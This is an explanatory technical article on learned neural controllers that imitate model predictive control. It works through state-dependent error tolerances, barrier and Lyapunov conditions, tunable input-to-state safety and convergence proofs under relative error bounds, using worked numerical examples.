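# State-dependent error tolerances and checks for learned controllers

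## What a learned controller is and why its errors matter unequally

A learned controller is a neural network that maps the measured state of a system, such as a drone, a chemical reactor or a car, to an action. Engineers usually train the network to imitate a slower controller that they already trust, then run it in that controller's place because it computes actions much faster. The imitation is never exact, and the harm from an error depends on the state. A drone thirty metres up can recover from a brief loss of thrust that would make it hit the ground from half a metre. Researchers who study state-dependent error tolerances try to quantify this difference, so that designers know how large an error is acceptable in each state and where to concentrate their checks.

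### The control loop and the reference controller

The state, written x, is the list of measured quantities that determine how the system moves next under a given action, written u. For a drone that moves only up and down, the state consists of altitude and vertical speed, and the action is the thrust of the rotors. In each cycle of a control loop, sensors measure the state, the controller computes an action, and the system moves to a new state. The cycle repeats many times a second or many times an hour. Engineers write the move to a new state as x⁺ = f(x, u), where f describes how the system moves and x⁺ is the state one time step later.

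The trusted controller, or reference controller, is often a model predictive controller (MPC). *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) outlines how it works. At each measurement, the MPC solves an optimization problem to find the lowest-cost sequence of actions over the next several steps from the current state, then applies only the first action. The cost typically adds up the squared distance from the target and the squared effort along the predicted path. Limits on the state and the action are hard constraints, so a plan that would break one is not a valid solution.

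The drawback is that this takes time. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) simulated a drone with a time step of 50 milliseconds. On a laptop, the MPC needed 42 milliseconds per action on average and 214 at worst, which is more than four time steps. A network trained on its actions never needed more than 2 milliseconds. For some systems, engineers can instead solve the problem in advance for every state and store the answers as a table of regions, each with its own simple formula. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the plan and the number of constraints, as Li and You (2026) point out in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*. A network takes the same time to compute an action for every state, however many examples it was trained on.

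### What the network loses, and how its error acts

A standard MPC design comes with proofs that the state converges to the target and that if the optimization problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step, so the system stays within its limits. These proofs cover the MPC's own actions, not those of a network that only approximates it. In a simple case given by Li and You, the MPC already acts at the limit of what the constraints permit, so even a tiny error in the wrong direction violates a constraint.

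To recover the guarantees, designers treat the error as a disturbance. Suppose the reference controller would choose u in state x and the network chooses u + e, where e is the approximation error. The system then moves to f(x, u + e) instead of f(x, u). The gap between these two states depends on how strongly the system reacts to its actions, and the Lipschitz constant measures this. It is the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. On a road that nowhere climbs more than 10 centimetres per metre, two points 50 metres apart cannot differ in height by more than 5 metres. If L is the Lipschitz constant of f in the action, and the error never exceeds ε in size, then

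‖f(x, u + e) − f(x, u)‖ ≤ L·ε.

The system therefore moves as it would under the reference controller, plus a push of at most L·ε per step in an unknown direction. Control engineers already know how to design for such pushes, because wind and imperfect models have the same effect. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. They designed an MPC that tolerates a bounded error in its own action, and proved that the system remains stable under the network as long as the approximation error stays below that bound.

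The drone weighs one kilogram, so a thrust error of 3 newtons over one step of 0.05 seconds changes its speed by 0.15 metres per second (L is 0.05 and ε is 3). These changes can add up. After 29 predicted steps, the worst-case deviation reaches about 9.4 metres in altitude and 9.4 metres per second in speed. The MPC has to keep its late predictions that far inside the true limits, which removes 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the speed range. The calculation is pessimistic because it leaves out any correction of the drift along the way, but in general a larger ε makes the network easier to train and leaves the MPC less room to plan in.

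### Terms for what engineers prove

A Lyapunov function is an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If it falls at every step, the system must end up at the target. For example, friction drains the energy of a marble in a bowl until it rests at the bottom, so we know where it will stop without tracing its path. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) describes how much work it normally takes to find such a function by hand. MPC provides one with little extra work, because under standard design choices the optimal cost that the controller computes is itself a Lyapunov function. The network's error then adds back some of the cost that the reference action would have removed.

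An invariant set is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. In a room with a working thermostat and a strong enough heater, the temperatures between 18 and 22 degrees could be such a set. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes two properties that are both commonly called "safe". A set is controlled invariant if some controller can keep the system in it, and forward invariant if the controller actually in use does so. An MPC that keeps a drone inside its limits therefore shows that the task is possible, but not that the network performs it.

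A barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary (Dawson and colleagues use the opposite sign). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Distance to the edge is a poor barrier function for this car, because at ten metres it may be going too fast to stop. Distance minus braking distance is a better one. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the condition that makes such a function useful, which is that h may fall no faster than a limit that shrinks to zero as h does. The controller therefore has a narrower choice of actions near the boundary than far from it, and an action error that is harmless in the middle of the safe set can be fatal at the boundary.

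A certificate is a proof, exact or with a stated probability, that a property holds on a given set of states. The proof is done once, not each time the controller runs, and it does not cover states outside that set. It also depends on its inputs. For a simulated chemical reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues needed to know how steeply the MPC's action changes from one state to the next, which they estimated at 10,000 sample points. If the action changes more steeply somewhere between those points, the guarantee may not hold there.

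While the system runs, a shield checks each action the learner proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a version that gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this version in a small grid world with lava. The software computes the risk of every state-action pair in advance, and at each training step it blocks the actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. The threshold determines how far the agent must stay from the lava.

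### The price of one bound for every state

The simplest requirement on a network is a uniform error bound, a single ε that holds in every state. Most proofs of the kind above use one. It is easy to state, but it requires the network to be as accurate in every state as it must be in the most demanding one.

For a system with two state variables and an action between −2 and 2, Yu and colleagues required an error below 0.00026. In their stability proof, the cost under the MPC falls at each step by at least half the squared distance to the target, and the network's error can add back at most a fixed amount that depends on the error bound ε. The cost must still fall in every state outside a small region around the target, inside which a simple linear controller takes over. The bound is so small because the guaranteed fall is smallest at the edge of that region. With their figures, the guaranteed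 fall is about 0.08 at the closest point of the edge and 1.8 at (0.85, −1.7), one of the states from which they started their test runs. By this measure the distant state has about 23 times as much slack, but the same error bound applies to both.

To meet the bound, the researchers generated six million solved examples and trained a network with eight hidden layers. They note that a smaller error would require an even larger network. Even so, only 91% of 100,000 sampled runs kept the error below the bound throughout. In a separate test, all 500,000 simulated runs reached the target without breaking a constraint. The researchers conclude that the guarantee is conservative. The difference between the two results suggests that many states could have tolerated more error than the bound allowed, at least in this one small system.

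The amount of training data follows the same logic. In the reactor of Alsmeier and colleagues the state consists of four concentrations. Their proof needs a training example close to every state, within a distance of

(ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_net),

where ε_D is the error permitted on the training examples themselves, and L_MPC and L_net are the Lipschitz constants of the MPC and the network. With ε = 0.05 the distance is 0.006 moles per litre, and covering the region took 6.4 million examples. Halving the distance in four dimensions would multiply that number by about sixteen. L_MPC is the steepest slope found anywhere, so one steep area forces dense sampling even where the MPC's action hardly changes. The largest error they saw in 16,000 test evaluations was below 0.0009, far inside the permitted 0.05. They name dividing the state space into parts as a way to reduce this waste, but leave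 it to future work.

Li and You argue that requiring the same error bound in every state can require a larger network. With such a uniform bound, their proof guarantees only that the system reaches a neighbourhood of the target whose size is proportional to the bound, so a designer who wants to get closer has to tighten the bound in every state. In their formula for a sufficient network size, halving the error at constant width means roughly doubling the depth for two state variables and quadrupling it for four. The formula covers the worst case, so smaller networks may be enough. Because a system far from its target can tolerate larger errors, Li and You propose a relative error bound, which grows in proportion to the distance from the target.

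A state-dependent tolerance, written δ(x), is the largest approximation error allowed in state x. For convergence, the tolerance must be smallest near the target, where little control cost remains to be removed. For safety, it must be smallest near the boundary of the safe set, which may be far from the target. In each state, δ(x) must satisfy the stricter of the two requirements.

### Allowed error and checking effort

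A designer can vary the allowed error, the checking effort, or both from state to state. Under a relative error bound, the tolerance varies, but a verifier may still examine every region equally closely. In verification-guided shielding, the requirement can be the same everywhere while the shield runs only in regions where an earlier proof failed. Li and You draw a similar distinction between their method and an earlier one that varies its sampling density to meet the same error bound in all states.

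It helps to distinguish a state's error tolerance from the amount of checking it needs. The tolerance depends on the system and what its designers require of it, while the sensible amount of checking also depends on how likely the network is to exceed that tolerance. A state with a tight tolerance may need no runtime check if a proof already covers it, and a state with a generous tolerance may need one if the training examples there were sparse.

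Engineers have long required more evidence of safety where failure would be more severe. In aviation, design assurance levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety, and the level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. Industrial safety standards similarly use four safety integrity levels. Both schemes grade whole components or functions. A flight-control program whose failure could cause a crash during landing is therefore at level A during cruise too, much as a uniform error bound holds every state to the tolerance of the most demanding one. State-dependent tolerances instead grade the individual states in which a single component operates.

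## Deciding how much error each state can bear

To find the tolerance δ(x), a designer writes the property the system must satisfy, such as reaching a target or staying clear of a wall, as a condition on the next state. The tolerance is the largest error for which the condition still holds. Each property gives its own map of tolerances over the state space.

### A goal and a wall

Take a robot that drives along a wall towards a goal. It is x metres from the goal and h metres from the wall. (In this example x is a single distance, and the full state is the pair (x, h).) Under the reference controller, the robot halves its distance to the goal at each step and keeps its distance to the wall. The network's error shifts the result by e₁ metres along the wall and e₂ metres across it:

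x⁺ = 0.5x + e₁

h⁺ = h + e₂

For convergence, suppose the designer requires the distance to the goal to shrink by at least 10% per step, so x⁺ ≤ 0.9x. Then e₁ can be at most 0.4x. For safety, suppose the robot may lose at most half of its distance to the wall in one step, so h⁺ ≥ 0.5h. Then the robot can drift towards the wall by at most 0.5h. If one number has to cover both errors, it is the smaller of the two limits:

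δ(x, h) = min(0.4x, 0.5h)

| Position (x, h) in metres | Limit from the goal | Limit from the wall | Tolerance δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 4 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| (10, 0.2) | 4 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| (0.1, 2) | 0.04 m | 1 m | 0.04 m |

The goal limits the tolerance at (0.1, 2), and the wall limits it at the other two positions. A designer who considered only the goal would give (10, 2) and (10, 0.2) the same tolerance, although the robot is ten times closer to the wall at (10, 0.2). A uniform bound for all three positions would have to be 0.04 m, 25 times stricter than (10, 2) requires.

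The designer chooses the percentages, and they change the map. If the robot has to cover 40% of the remaining distance per step instead of 10%, the limit from the goal drops from 0.4x to 0.1x. At the wall, requiring only h⁺ ≥ 0 would prevent a collision in the next step, but the robot could end that step touching the wall, with no tolerance left. Under the halving rule, a robot that starts 2 metres away and always drifts as far as the rule allows is at 1 metre, then 0.5, then 0.25, and never reaches the wall. Using a single number for each state can also be stricter than necessary in one direction. At (10, 0.2) the robot can be off by 4 metres along the wall but only by 0.1 metres perpendicular to it, so a designer who can measure the two errors separately is better off keeping two maps.

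### Slack divided by slope

The same calculation works for more complicated systems if the required property is a linear inequality in the action. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, write both convergence and safety in this form. They work in continuous time, where the rate of change ẋ takes the place of the next state x⁺, and they assume that the action enters linearly: ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. For convergence, the Lyapunov function V has to fall at least at a rate W(x):

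∇V·f(x) + ∇V·g(x)u ≤ −W(x)

Here ∇V is the gradient of V, and the left side is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. For safety, the barrier function h may fall no faster than α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0:

∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

A tolerance follows in one step. Suppose the reference action satisfies an inequality with an amount s(x) to spare (the slack), and let b(x) be the factor that multiplies the action (the slope). An error e uses up at most ‖b(x)‖·‖e‖ of the slack, so the inequality still holds as long as

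‖e‖ ≤ s(x) / ‖b(x)‖

With several requirements, δ(x) is the smallest of these ratios.

Mestres and colleagues simulate a point that moves at whatever velocity the controller commands. V is half the squared distance to the target, and W is 0.1 times the squared distance. If a reference controller heads for the target at a speed of half the distance, the slack is 0.4 times the squared distance and the slope is the distance, so the tolerance is 0.4 times the distance, as for the robot and its goal. One of their obstacles is a circle of radius 1. The barrier function for this circle alone is d² − 1, where d is the distance to its centre. If the point is passing by without getting closer and α(h) = h, the tolerance is (d² − 1)/(2d), which is 1.33 at d = 3 and 0.095 at d = 1.1, just outside the circle.

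The slack depends on the reference controller as well as on the system. A common design picks the action closest to some desired action that still satisfies the inequalities. Wherever an inequality prevents the controller from taking the desired action, the slack is zero, so there is no tolerance for errors in the direction that violates that inequality. Mestres and colleagues instead minimize a cost that grows to infinity as the action approaches the limit of any inequality, so their controller always keeps some slack. They trained a network on about 25,000 examples from this controller. From the starting points they chose, the network steered the point around all three obstacles but brought it only into a small neighbourhood of the target. When an optimizer refined the network's action during the run, the point converged to the target. We would expect this from the tolerance map, because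 the tolerance for convergence shrinks to zero at the target and the network's error does not.

### How far an error can push the system past the boundary

With α(h) = h, the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) lets a barrier value of 2 fall at up to 2 per second, and a value of 0.2 at up to 0.2 per second. The halving rule for the robot and the wall is a step-by-step version of this condition.

A controller that satisfies the condition exactly may still fail under a small error. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, give a system with one variable, ẋ = −x + x²u, which is safe as long as x ≤ 2. The controller u = 0 is safe because x then shrinks by itself. But if an error adds a constant 1 to the action when x = 2, x starts to rise at a rate of 2 and grows without limit. The slack-and-slope formula gives a tolerance of 2/x² for positive x, which is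 0.5 at the boundary, half the size of the error.

Their remedy is to add an action of −x², which pushes the system away from the boundary, most strongly where the system is most sensitive to its actions. If the error never exceeds ε, a system that starts in the safe set then never goes beyond x = 2 + ε²/4 in the worst case, or 2.25 for an error of 1. With the constant error of 1, the corrected controller drives x back inwards from the boundary.

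Kolathaya and Ames call a set input-to-state safe if a bounded error can push the system out of it only by a limited amount, which grows from zero with the size of the error. Formally, the slightly larger set where h(x) ≥ −γ(ε) is forward invariant, where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The corrected controller achieves this in general by adding b(x)/τ to the action, where b(x) is the effect of the action on h and τ is a positive constant. The correction raises ḣ by ‖b‖²/τ, and the error can lower it by at most ‖b‖·ε. The net loss is therefore at most τε²/4, which occurs at ‖b‖ = τε/2. With α(h) = h, h can never fall below −τε²/4.

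A small τ therefore keeps the system close to the safe set, but it makes the correction strong in every state, even those far from danger. In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021) solve this by letting τ depend on h. They use τ(h) = τ₀·e^(λh), so the correction is strongest at the boundary and fades quickly inside the safe set. Their proof requires that τ never decreases as h grows.

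Their small example has two state variables, which we can picture as distance to an obstacle (x₁, in metres) and approach speed (x₂, in metres per second). The action is an acceleration, and the state is safe while x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, so the vehicle must stay at least one second away at its current speed. The plain controller brings the vehicle to rest 1 metre from the obstacle, but a disturbance of up to 3 repeatedly pushes it out of the safe set. Their formulas give the following figures for three versions of the correction.

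| Correction | Strength at the boundary (h = 0) | Strength at h = 2 | Guaranteed limit on how far h falls below zero | Resting distance without disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, τ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 2 m |
| Constant, τ = 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.225 | 11 m |
| Tunable, τ₀ = e⁻², λ = 2 | 7.4 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.4 m |

The tunable version gives about the same guarantee as the strong constant correction, but the vehicle stops 1.4 metres from the obstacle instead of 11. If no overshoot is acceptable, designers can apply the method to a smaller set, small enough that its enlarged version still lies inside the true limits.

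The bound ε on the error is the same in every state here, but the controller's response varies. The correction adds ‖b(x)‖/τ(h) to the error that a state can bear before the barrier condition fails. At the boundary in this example, it adds 7.4, well above the disturbance of 3. A designer can therefore deal with a sensitive boundary by making the network more accurate there or by making the correction stronger. A stronger correction does not require more training, because the correction is a formula that the designer can add to the network's output.

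Alan and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a heavy truck that follows another vehicle and receives that vehicle's speed and acceleration by radio. They designed the controllers with a simple model and tested them on a detailed one that included the engine, gearbox, tyres and brakes. The delays in these components acted as the disturbance. The vehicle ahead followed a recording of real emergency braking in city traffic, from 15 metres per second to a stop. The plain controller avoided a crash but left the safe set. A constant correction with τ = 2.5 also left the safe set. One with τ = 1.5 stayed inside but kept a long gap even at constant speed, which would encourage other drivers to cut in. The tunable controller stayed inside without the long gap. They tested only this braking scenario and had yet to test the method on a real truck.

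### When the actuators cannot deliver the correction

A strong correction near the boundary is useful only if the brakes or motors can produce it. Alan and colleagues chose their parameters without a proof that the resulting action stays within such limits. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, add one. For each state, they take the strongest action available and calculate the margin m(x) by which it satisfies the plain barrier condition. The corrected condition is then achievable exactly when

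τ(h(x)) ≥ ‖b(x)‖² / m(x)

Weaker actuators make m(x) smaller, so τ has to be larger and the guaranteed overshoot grows. If m(x) is negative, no choice of τ helps, because even the plain barrier condition cannot be met. In the obstacle example, suppose acceleration is limited to 15 in either direction. At a distance of 1 metre and an approach speed of 1 metre per second, τ must be at least 1/14, about 0.07. One of the settings that Li and colleagues tried gives 0.018 there, and in their simulation it required more acceleration than the limit allows.

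When τ has the exponential form, taking logarithms turns the condition into a linear inequality in ln τ₀ and λ. Li and colleagues evaluate it at sampled states, add a margin for the gaps between samples, and find the best pair of values by linear programming before the system runs. They tested this on a simulated cruise controller that could brake at up to 6 metres per second squared but accelerate at only 0.8. With the optimised values, the controller stayed within these limits and followed at a shorter distance than the hand-tuned versions, one of which exceeded them.

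The published run does not establish the guarantee for the whole safe set. The margin between samples depends on how steeply h changes. Li and colleagues set this slope to 0.2, but it must be at least 1 because h changes by one metre for every metre of gap. Their parameters also fail the condition at the boundary, where h = 0. With both vehicles at a steady 15 metres per second, τ must be at least 0.26 there, but the chosen function gives 0.0056. The theory's check on the actuators also covers only the original safe set, although an error may push the system slightly outside it, where the correction is largest.

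### Planning around the error expected in each state

The designer can also specify how much error to expect in each state, rather than work out how much each state can bear, and MPC then accounts for that error when planning.

The usual method is tube MPC. The controller plans a path as if there were no disturbances, and a simpler controller steers the system back whenever it drifts off this path. The tube is the set of all states the system may then reach, and a plan is valid only if the whole tube stays within the limits. Standard tube MPC assumes the worst disturbance in every state. *State-Dependent Dynamic Tube MPC* (Surma and Jamshidnejad, 2023) replaces this with a disturbance set W(x) that varies with the state, and recalculates the tube's width at each step of the plan. The resulting tube always lies inside the standard one.

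Suppose the steering halves a robot's drift at each step, and disturbances add at most 10 centimetres per step at full speed but only 2 at low speed. At full speed, the drift can reach 20 centimetres. If a corridor leaves 15 centimetres on either side, standard tube MPC finds no valid plan through it. A planner that uses W(x) can slow the robot down before it enters. The largest possible drift then falls from 20 centimetres to 12 after one step, which fits within the corridor, and to 8 after two.

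Surma and Jamshidnejad estimate W(x) with fuzzy logic, which turns an expert's rules of thumb into a function that the robot can adjust as it collects data. In their simulations of search-and-rescue robots, the method found plans in more cases than standard tube MPC and left less room unused. The guarantee holds only if W(x) contains every disturbance that occurs.

The method is also slow, taking minutes per action in a later application to a wheeled robot. Surma and Jamshidnejad (2024), in *Approximate SDD-TMPC with Spiking Neural Networks*, therefore trained networks that imitate it in milliseconds and treated the approximation error as one more disturbance. They set the same error limit in every state, 20% of the maximum input. A speed error moves the robot along the direction it faces, so the disturbance set still varies with the state.

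Across 1,168 examples, the network for forward speed was never off by more than 15.6%, but the network for turning exceeded the 20% limit four times, by at most 3.3 percentage points, and the safety proof does not cover those cases. Surma and Jamshidnejad found that occasionally exceeding the limit had little effect in simulation and that a higher limit would make the controller too cautious. The robot also stopped a few centimetres from its target, whereas the original MPC reached it.

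This approach is circular. The network imitates an MPC whose plans already depend on the assumed error, so the designer has to fix the error set before training and can check it only afterwards. If the network's error falls outside the set, the designer needs either a better network or a larger set, which requires new training data. Each training example took an hour to compute, so repeating the cycle takes a lot of computing time. A map with a different expected error in each state would have to pass the same check state by state.

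### A tolerance is not a measure of harm

A small δ(x) does not necessarily mean that errors at x have worse consequences. In the goal-and-wall example, the tightest tolerance, 0.04 metres, applies at (0.1, 2), where the robot is about to arrive and has two metres of free space beside it. An error of 10 centimetres there could leave it 15 centimetres from the goal instead of 5, which may not matter at all. At (10, 0.2), a large enough error means a collision, yet the tolerance is 0.1 metres, more than twice as large.

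Distance to the boundary does not measure harm either. The value of h is the same whether the boundary is a foam wall or the edge of a loading dock. In the truck simulation, the plain controller left the safe set without causing any damage. The boundary there is a following distance, given by a formula whose parameters Alan and colleagues chose to keep the truck more than one second behind the vehicle ahead. When both vehicles drive at 15 metres per second, the formula requires a gap of about 21 metres. A truck 20 metres behind is outside the safe set but has not hit anything. The formula is also the same whether the vehicle ahead is an empty trailer or a full school bus.

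The designer can account for severity when choosing the safe set. If the robot drives along a loading dock, the designer may require it to stay at least half a metre from the edge. The limit from the wall then becomes 0.5(h − 0.5). At 2 metres from the edge, it falls only from 1 metre to 0.75, but at 0.6 metres it falls from 0.3 metres to 0.05. The designer can also loosen a requirement this way. If stopping within 5 centimetres of the goal is good enough, the designer can stop requiring further progress inside that distance, and the limit at 1 centimetre from the goal rises from 0.4 centimetres to 4.5.

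A designer could also weight the limits by severity, for example by dividing the limit set by the wall by 5 where people work beside the robot's path, which lowers it from 1 metre to 0.2 metres at (10, 2). The stricter limit helps only if the model is inexact or the network exceeds its tolerance, because otherwise the original limit already rules out any collision. This suggests using severity mainly to decide how much to check. Suppose a network exceeds its tolerance once in a thousand visits to either of two states, causing a 50-euro scrape in one and an injury costing a million euros in the other. The expected loss per visit is 5 cents in the first state and 1,000 euros in the second, even if δ(x) is the same in both.

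These figures have to come from people who know what lies beyond the boundary, such as a safety engineer who knows where staff walk, or a regulator who sets a minimum following distance. They cannot come from the equations of motion, which describe how the system moves but not how much harm a collision would do. The expert knowledge in Surma and Jamshidnejad's fuzzy rules does not supply them either, because those rules describe how large the disturbances are. For an AI agent with open-ended tasks, someone or something has to estimate the stakes while the agent works. For a robot or a truck, the designer can usually set them in advance, but if nobody does, the calculation treats every breach of the safe set as equally bad.

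## Proving convergence when the allowed error grows with distance from the target

In the goal-and-wall example, the robot could be off by up to 0.4 times its distance to the goal. That limit was easy to find because one formula, x⁺ = 0.5x + e₁, described every step. An MPC has no single formula like this, because its action follows different rules in different regions, depending on which constraints limit the plan. For linear systems, which move as x⁺ = Ax + Bu with fixed matrices A and B, Li and You still prove an error limit proportional to the distance from the target.

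### How fast the MPC lowers the cost

The proof follows the optimal cost v(x), the cost of the best plan from state x, which serves as the Lyapunov function. The target is the origin, so ‖x‖ is the distance from it. On an invariant set S around the target, there are positive constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ such that

c₁‖x‖² ≤ v(x) ≤ c₂‖x‖²

and, if u is the MPC's action,

v(Ax + Bu) ≤ v(x) − c₃‖x‖².

The first line means that the cost grows roughly with the square of the distance. The second means that each step reduces the cost by at least c₃ times the squared distance. Since ‖x‖² is at least v(x)/c₂, each step reduces the cost by at least a fraction c₃/c₂.

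Li and You calculate these constants for a double integrator, such as a cart on a frictionless track. The state is the cart's position and velocity, and the action is an acceleration between −1 and 1. The position must stay within 10 of the target and the velocity within 5 of zero. The MPC's action is given by a simple formula in each of 115 regions, few enough to calculate the constants region by region instead of estimating them from samples. They get c₁ = 1.069, c₂ = 15.83 and c₃ = 1.000, so the cost falls by at least 6.3% per step under the MPC.

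### What a global Lipschitz constant gives

Now let the network act in place of the MPC, with an error of at most δ in every state. The next state then lies at most ‖B‖δ from where the MPC would have put it, where ‖B‖ measures how strongly the action moves the system. To find out how much cost this can add, we need to know how steeply v changes. The usual answer is a global Lipschitz constant L_v, the steepest slope of v anywhere in S. The error then adds at most L_v‖B‖δ, and

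v(x⁺) ≤ (1 − c₃/c₂)·v(x) + L_v‖B‖δ.

Far from the target, the MPC reduces the cost v by more than the error can increase it. The two amounts are equal when v has fallen to (c₂/c₃)·L_v‖B‖δ, and below this level the proof no longer guarantees that v decreases. The states below this level form a residual set, which the system reaches and then stays in. The level is proportional to δ and cost grows with the square of the distance from the target, so the set's radius is O(√δ). Li and You trace this result to *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021).

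A radius of O(√δ) is expensive for a designer who wants to get close to the target, since getting ten times closer takes an error a hundred times smaller. It also cannot be the true behaviour of a linear system. Close to the target no constraint limits the plan, so the MPC's action is simply u = Kx for a fixed matrix K, and the network moves the system to

x⁺ = (A + BK)x + Be.

If we double both x and e, the equation still holds. Doubling the error therefore doubles the size of the residual set, so the square root must come from the proof.

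The proof gives a loose bound for the robot because it uses the steepest slope of the Lyapunov function at every distance. If the function is v = x² and the robot starts within 10 metres of the goal, the steepest slope is 20, at 10 metres. With this slope, an error of at most 1 centimetre per step adds at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 to v, while halving the distance removes 0.75x². The two are equal at x = 0.52, so the proof guarantees only that the robot gets within 52 centimetres of the goal. The robot actually gets within 2 centimetres, where 0.5x + 0.01 equals x. The slope of x² there is 0.04, which is 1/500 of the slope used in the proof.

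### A slope that shrinks towards the target

For v = x² there is an obvious improvement, since

|x₁² − x₂²| = |x₁ + x₂|·|x₁ − x₂| ≤ 2·max(|x₁|, |x₂|)·|x₁ − x₂|.

The slope in this inequality depends on how far the two points are from the target. Li and You prove that the MPC's cost has the same property:

|v(x₁) − v(x₂)| ≤ c₀·max(‖x₁‖, ‖x₂‖)·‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The cost v satisfies |v(x₁) − v(x₂)| ≤ c₀·max(‖x₁‖, ‖x₂‖)·‖x₁ − x₂‖, a property called state-dependent Lipschitz continuity. To prove this, write v as a sum of weighted squares, one for each state and action in the plan. Each planned quantity f is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the current state, so it has a Lipschitz constant L_f. At the target the best plan is to do nothing, so every planned quantity is zero there, and ‖f(x)‖ is at most L_f‖x‖. The difference between the squares at x₁ and x₂ factors into a difference, which is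 at most L_f‖x₁ − x₂‖, times a sum, which is at most 2L_f·max(‖x₁‖, ‖x₂‖). Each term of the cost therefore contributes 2L_f² times its weight to c₀.

Li and You apply this to the two possible next states, one under the MPC and one under the network. The two are at most ‖B‖δ apart, and their distance from the target is at most a fixed multiple of ‖x‖ plus ‖B‖δ. This gives

v(x⁺) ≤ (1 − c₃/c₂)·v(x) + c₄‖x‖δ + c₅δ²,

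with c₄ = c₀(‖A‖ + L_u‖B‖)‖B‖ and c₅ = c₀‖B‖², where L_u is the Lipschitz constant of the MPC's action. The main error term now shrinks as the system approaches the target.

The same calculation is exact for the robot. Its next cost is (0.5x + e)² = 0.25x² + xe + e². The reference controller reduces the cost by 0.75x², and the error adds at most |x|δ + δ². These are equal at |x| = 2δ, which gives the correct distance of 2 centimetres.

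In general, the cost keeps falling until

(c₃/c₂)·v = c₄δ·√(v/c₁) + c₅δ².

This equation is quadratic in √v, and its solution is v = c₆δ², where c₆ depends only on c₁ to c₅. The cost level of the residual set is therefore proportional to δ², and its radius is proportional to δ, as the doubling argument requires.

### The two results on the double integrator

For the cart, c₄ = 56.84, c₅ = 246.9 and c₆ = 7.652 × 10⁵. The older analysis uses L_v = 273 and ‖B‖ = 1.118. Li and You trained a network for this system and certified that its error never exceeds 9.05 × 10⁻⁴ in S. For this error, their analysis guarantees convergence to a set with cost level 0.63, which puts the cart within about 0.77 of the target. The older analysis guarantees convergence to a set with cost level 4.37, which puts it within 2.0.

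The gap widens as the designer asks for more precision. The constants imply the following limits on the error in every state.

| Guaranteed final distance | Largest error with the global slope | Largest error with the state-dependent slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.1 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The older analysis gives a lower cost level for large errors. Its level is 15.83 × 273 × 1.118 × δ, or about 4,830δ, and the newer one is 765,200δ². The two are equal at δ ≈ 0.0063. At δ = 0.0078, the largest error that Li and You's theorem permits, the older level is about 38 and the newer one 46. The newer level is higher there because c₄‖x‖ keeps growing with distance and exceeds the global slope beyond about 5.4 from the target. Both inequalities are valid, so a designer can calculate both sets and use the smaller one.

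The advantage at small errors also depends on how carefully the designer calculates the constants. Li and You found c₄ and c₅ by searching all the regions of the MPC's formula. With the general expressions for c₄ and c₅ given above, c₆ would be 19 times larger, and the cost level for the certified network would be about 12, worse than the older 4.37. On this system, the general expressions would improve on the older result only if the error were below about 0.0003.

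### Letting the error grow with the distance

The O(δ) result still assumes the largest error in every state. Fabiani and Goulart note that an error above their limit would prevent convergence only if it also occurred in the most harmful place. We can use the state-dependent slope to help locate that place. The MPC reduces the cost by an amount proportional to ‖x‖², while the error increases it by about c₄‖x‖δ. The ratio of the reduction to the increase grows in proportion to ‖x‖, so the system can tolerate ten times as much error at ten times the distance from the target.

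This is the basis of Li and You's relative bound:

‖error‖ ≤ c₈‖x‖.

The error now adds at most (c₄c₈ + c₅c₈²)‖x‖² to the cost. Since ‖x‖² is at most v/c₁, this is at most (c₄c₈ + c₅c₈²)/c₁ times the cost, while the MPC removes at least c₃/c₂ times the cost. The cost therefore falls at every step if

c₄c₈ + c₅c₈² < c₁c₃/c₂.

In this case the system converges to the target itself, with no residual set. For the robot, the condition is c₈ + c₈² < 0.75, so c₈ must be below 0.5. This limit is correct because an error of half the distance could cancel all the progress the reference controller makes.

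For the double integrator, the right side is 1.069 × 1.000 / 15.83 = 0.0675, and solving for c₈ gives a limit of about 0.00118. Li and You do not state this limit, but it follows from their constants. At a distance of 5 from the target, it allows an error of about 0.006 in the network's acceleration, which ranges from −1 to 1.

At the limit itself the error could add back everything the MPC removes, so a designer has to choose a smaller c₈. How much smaller depends on how fast the system should converge. The same constants give these rates:

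| c₈ | Guaranteed fall in cost per step | Steps to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no error) | 6.3% | 11 |
| 0.00059 (half the limit) | 3.2% | 22 |
| 0.00106 (90% of the limit) | 0.6% | about 110 |

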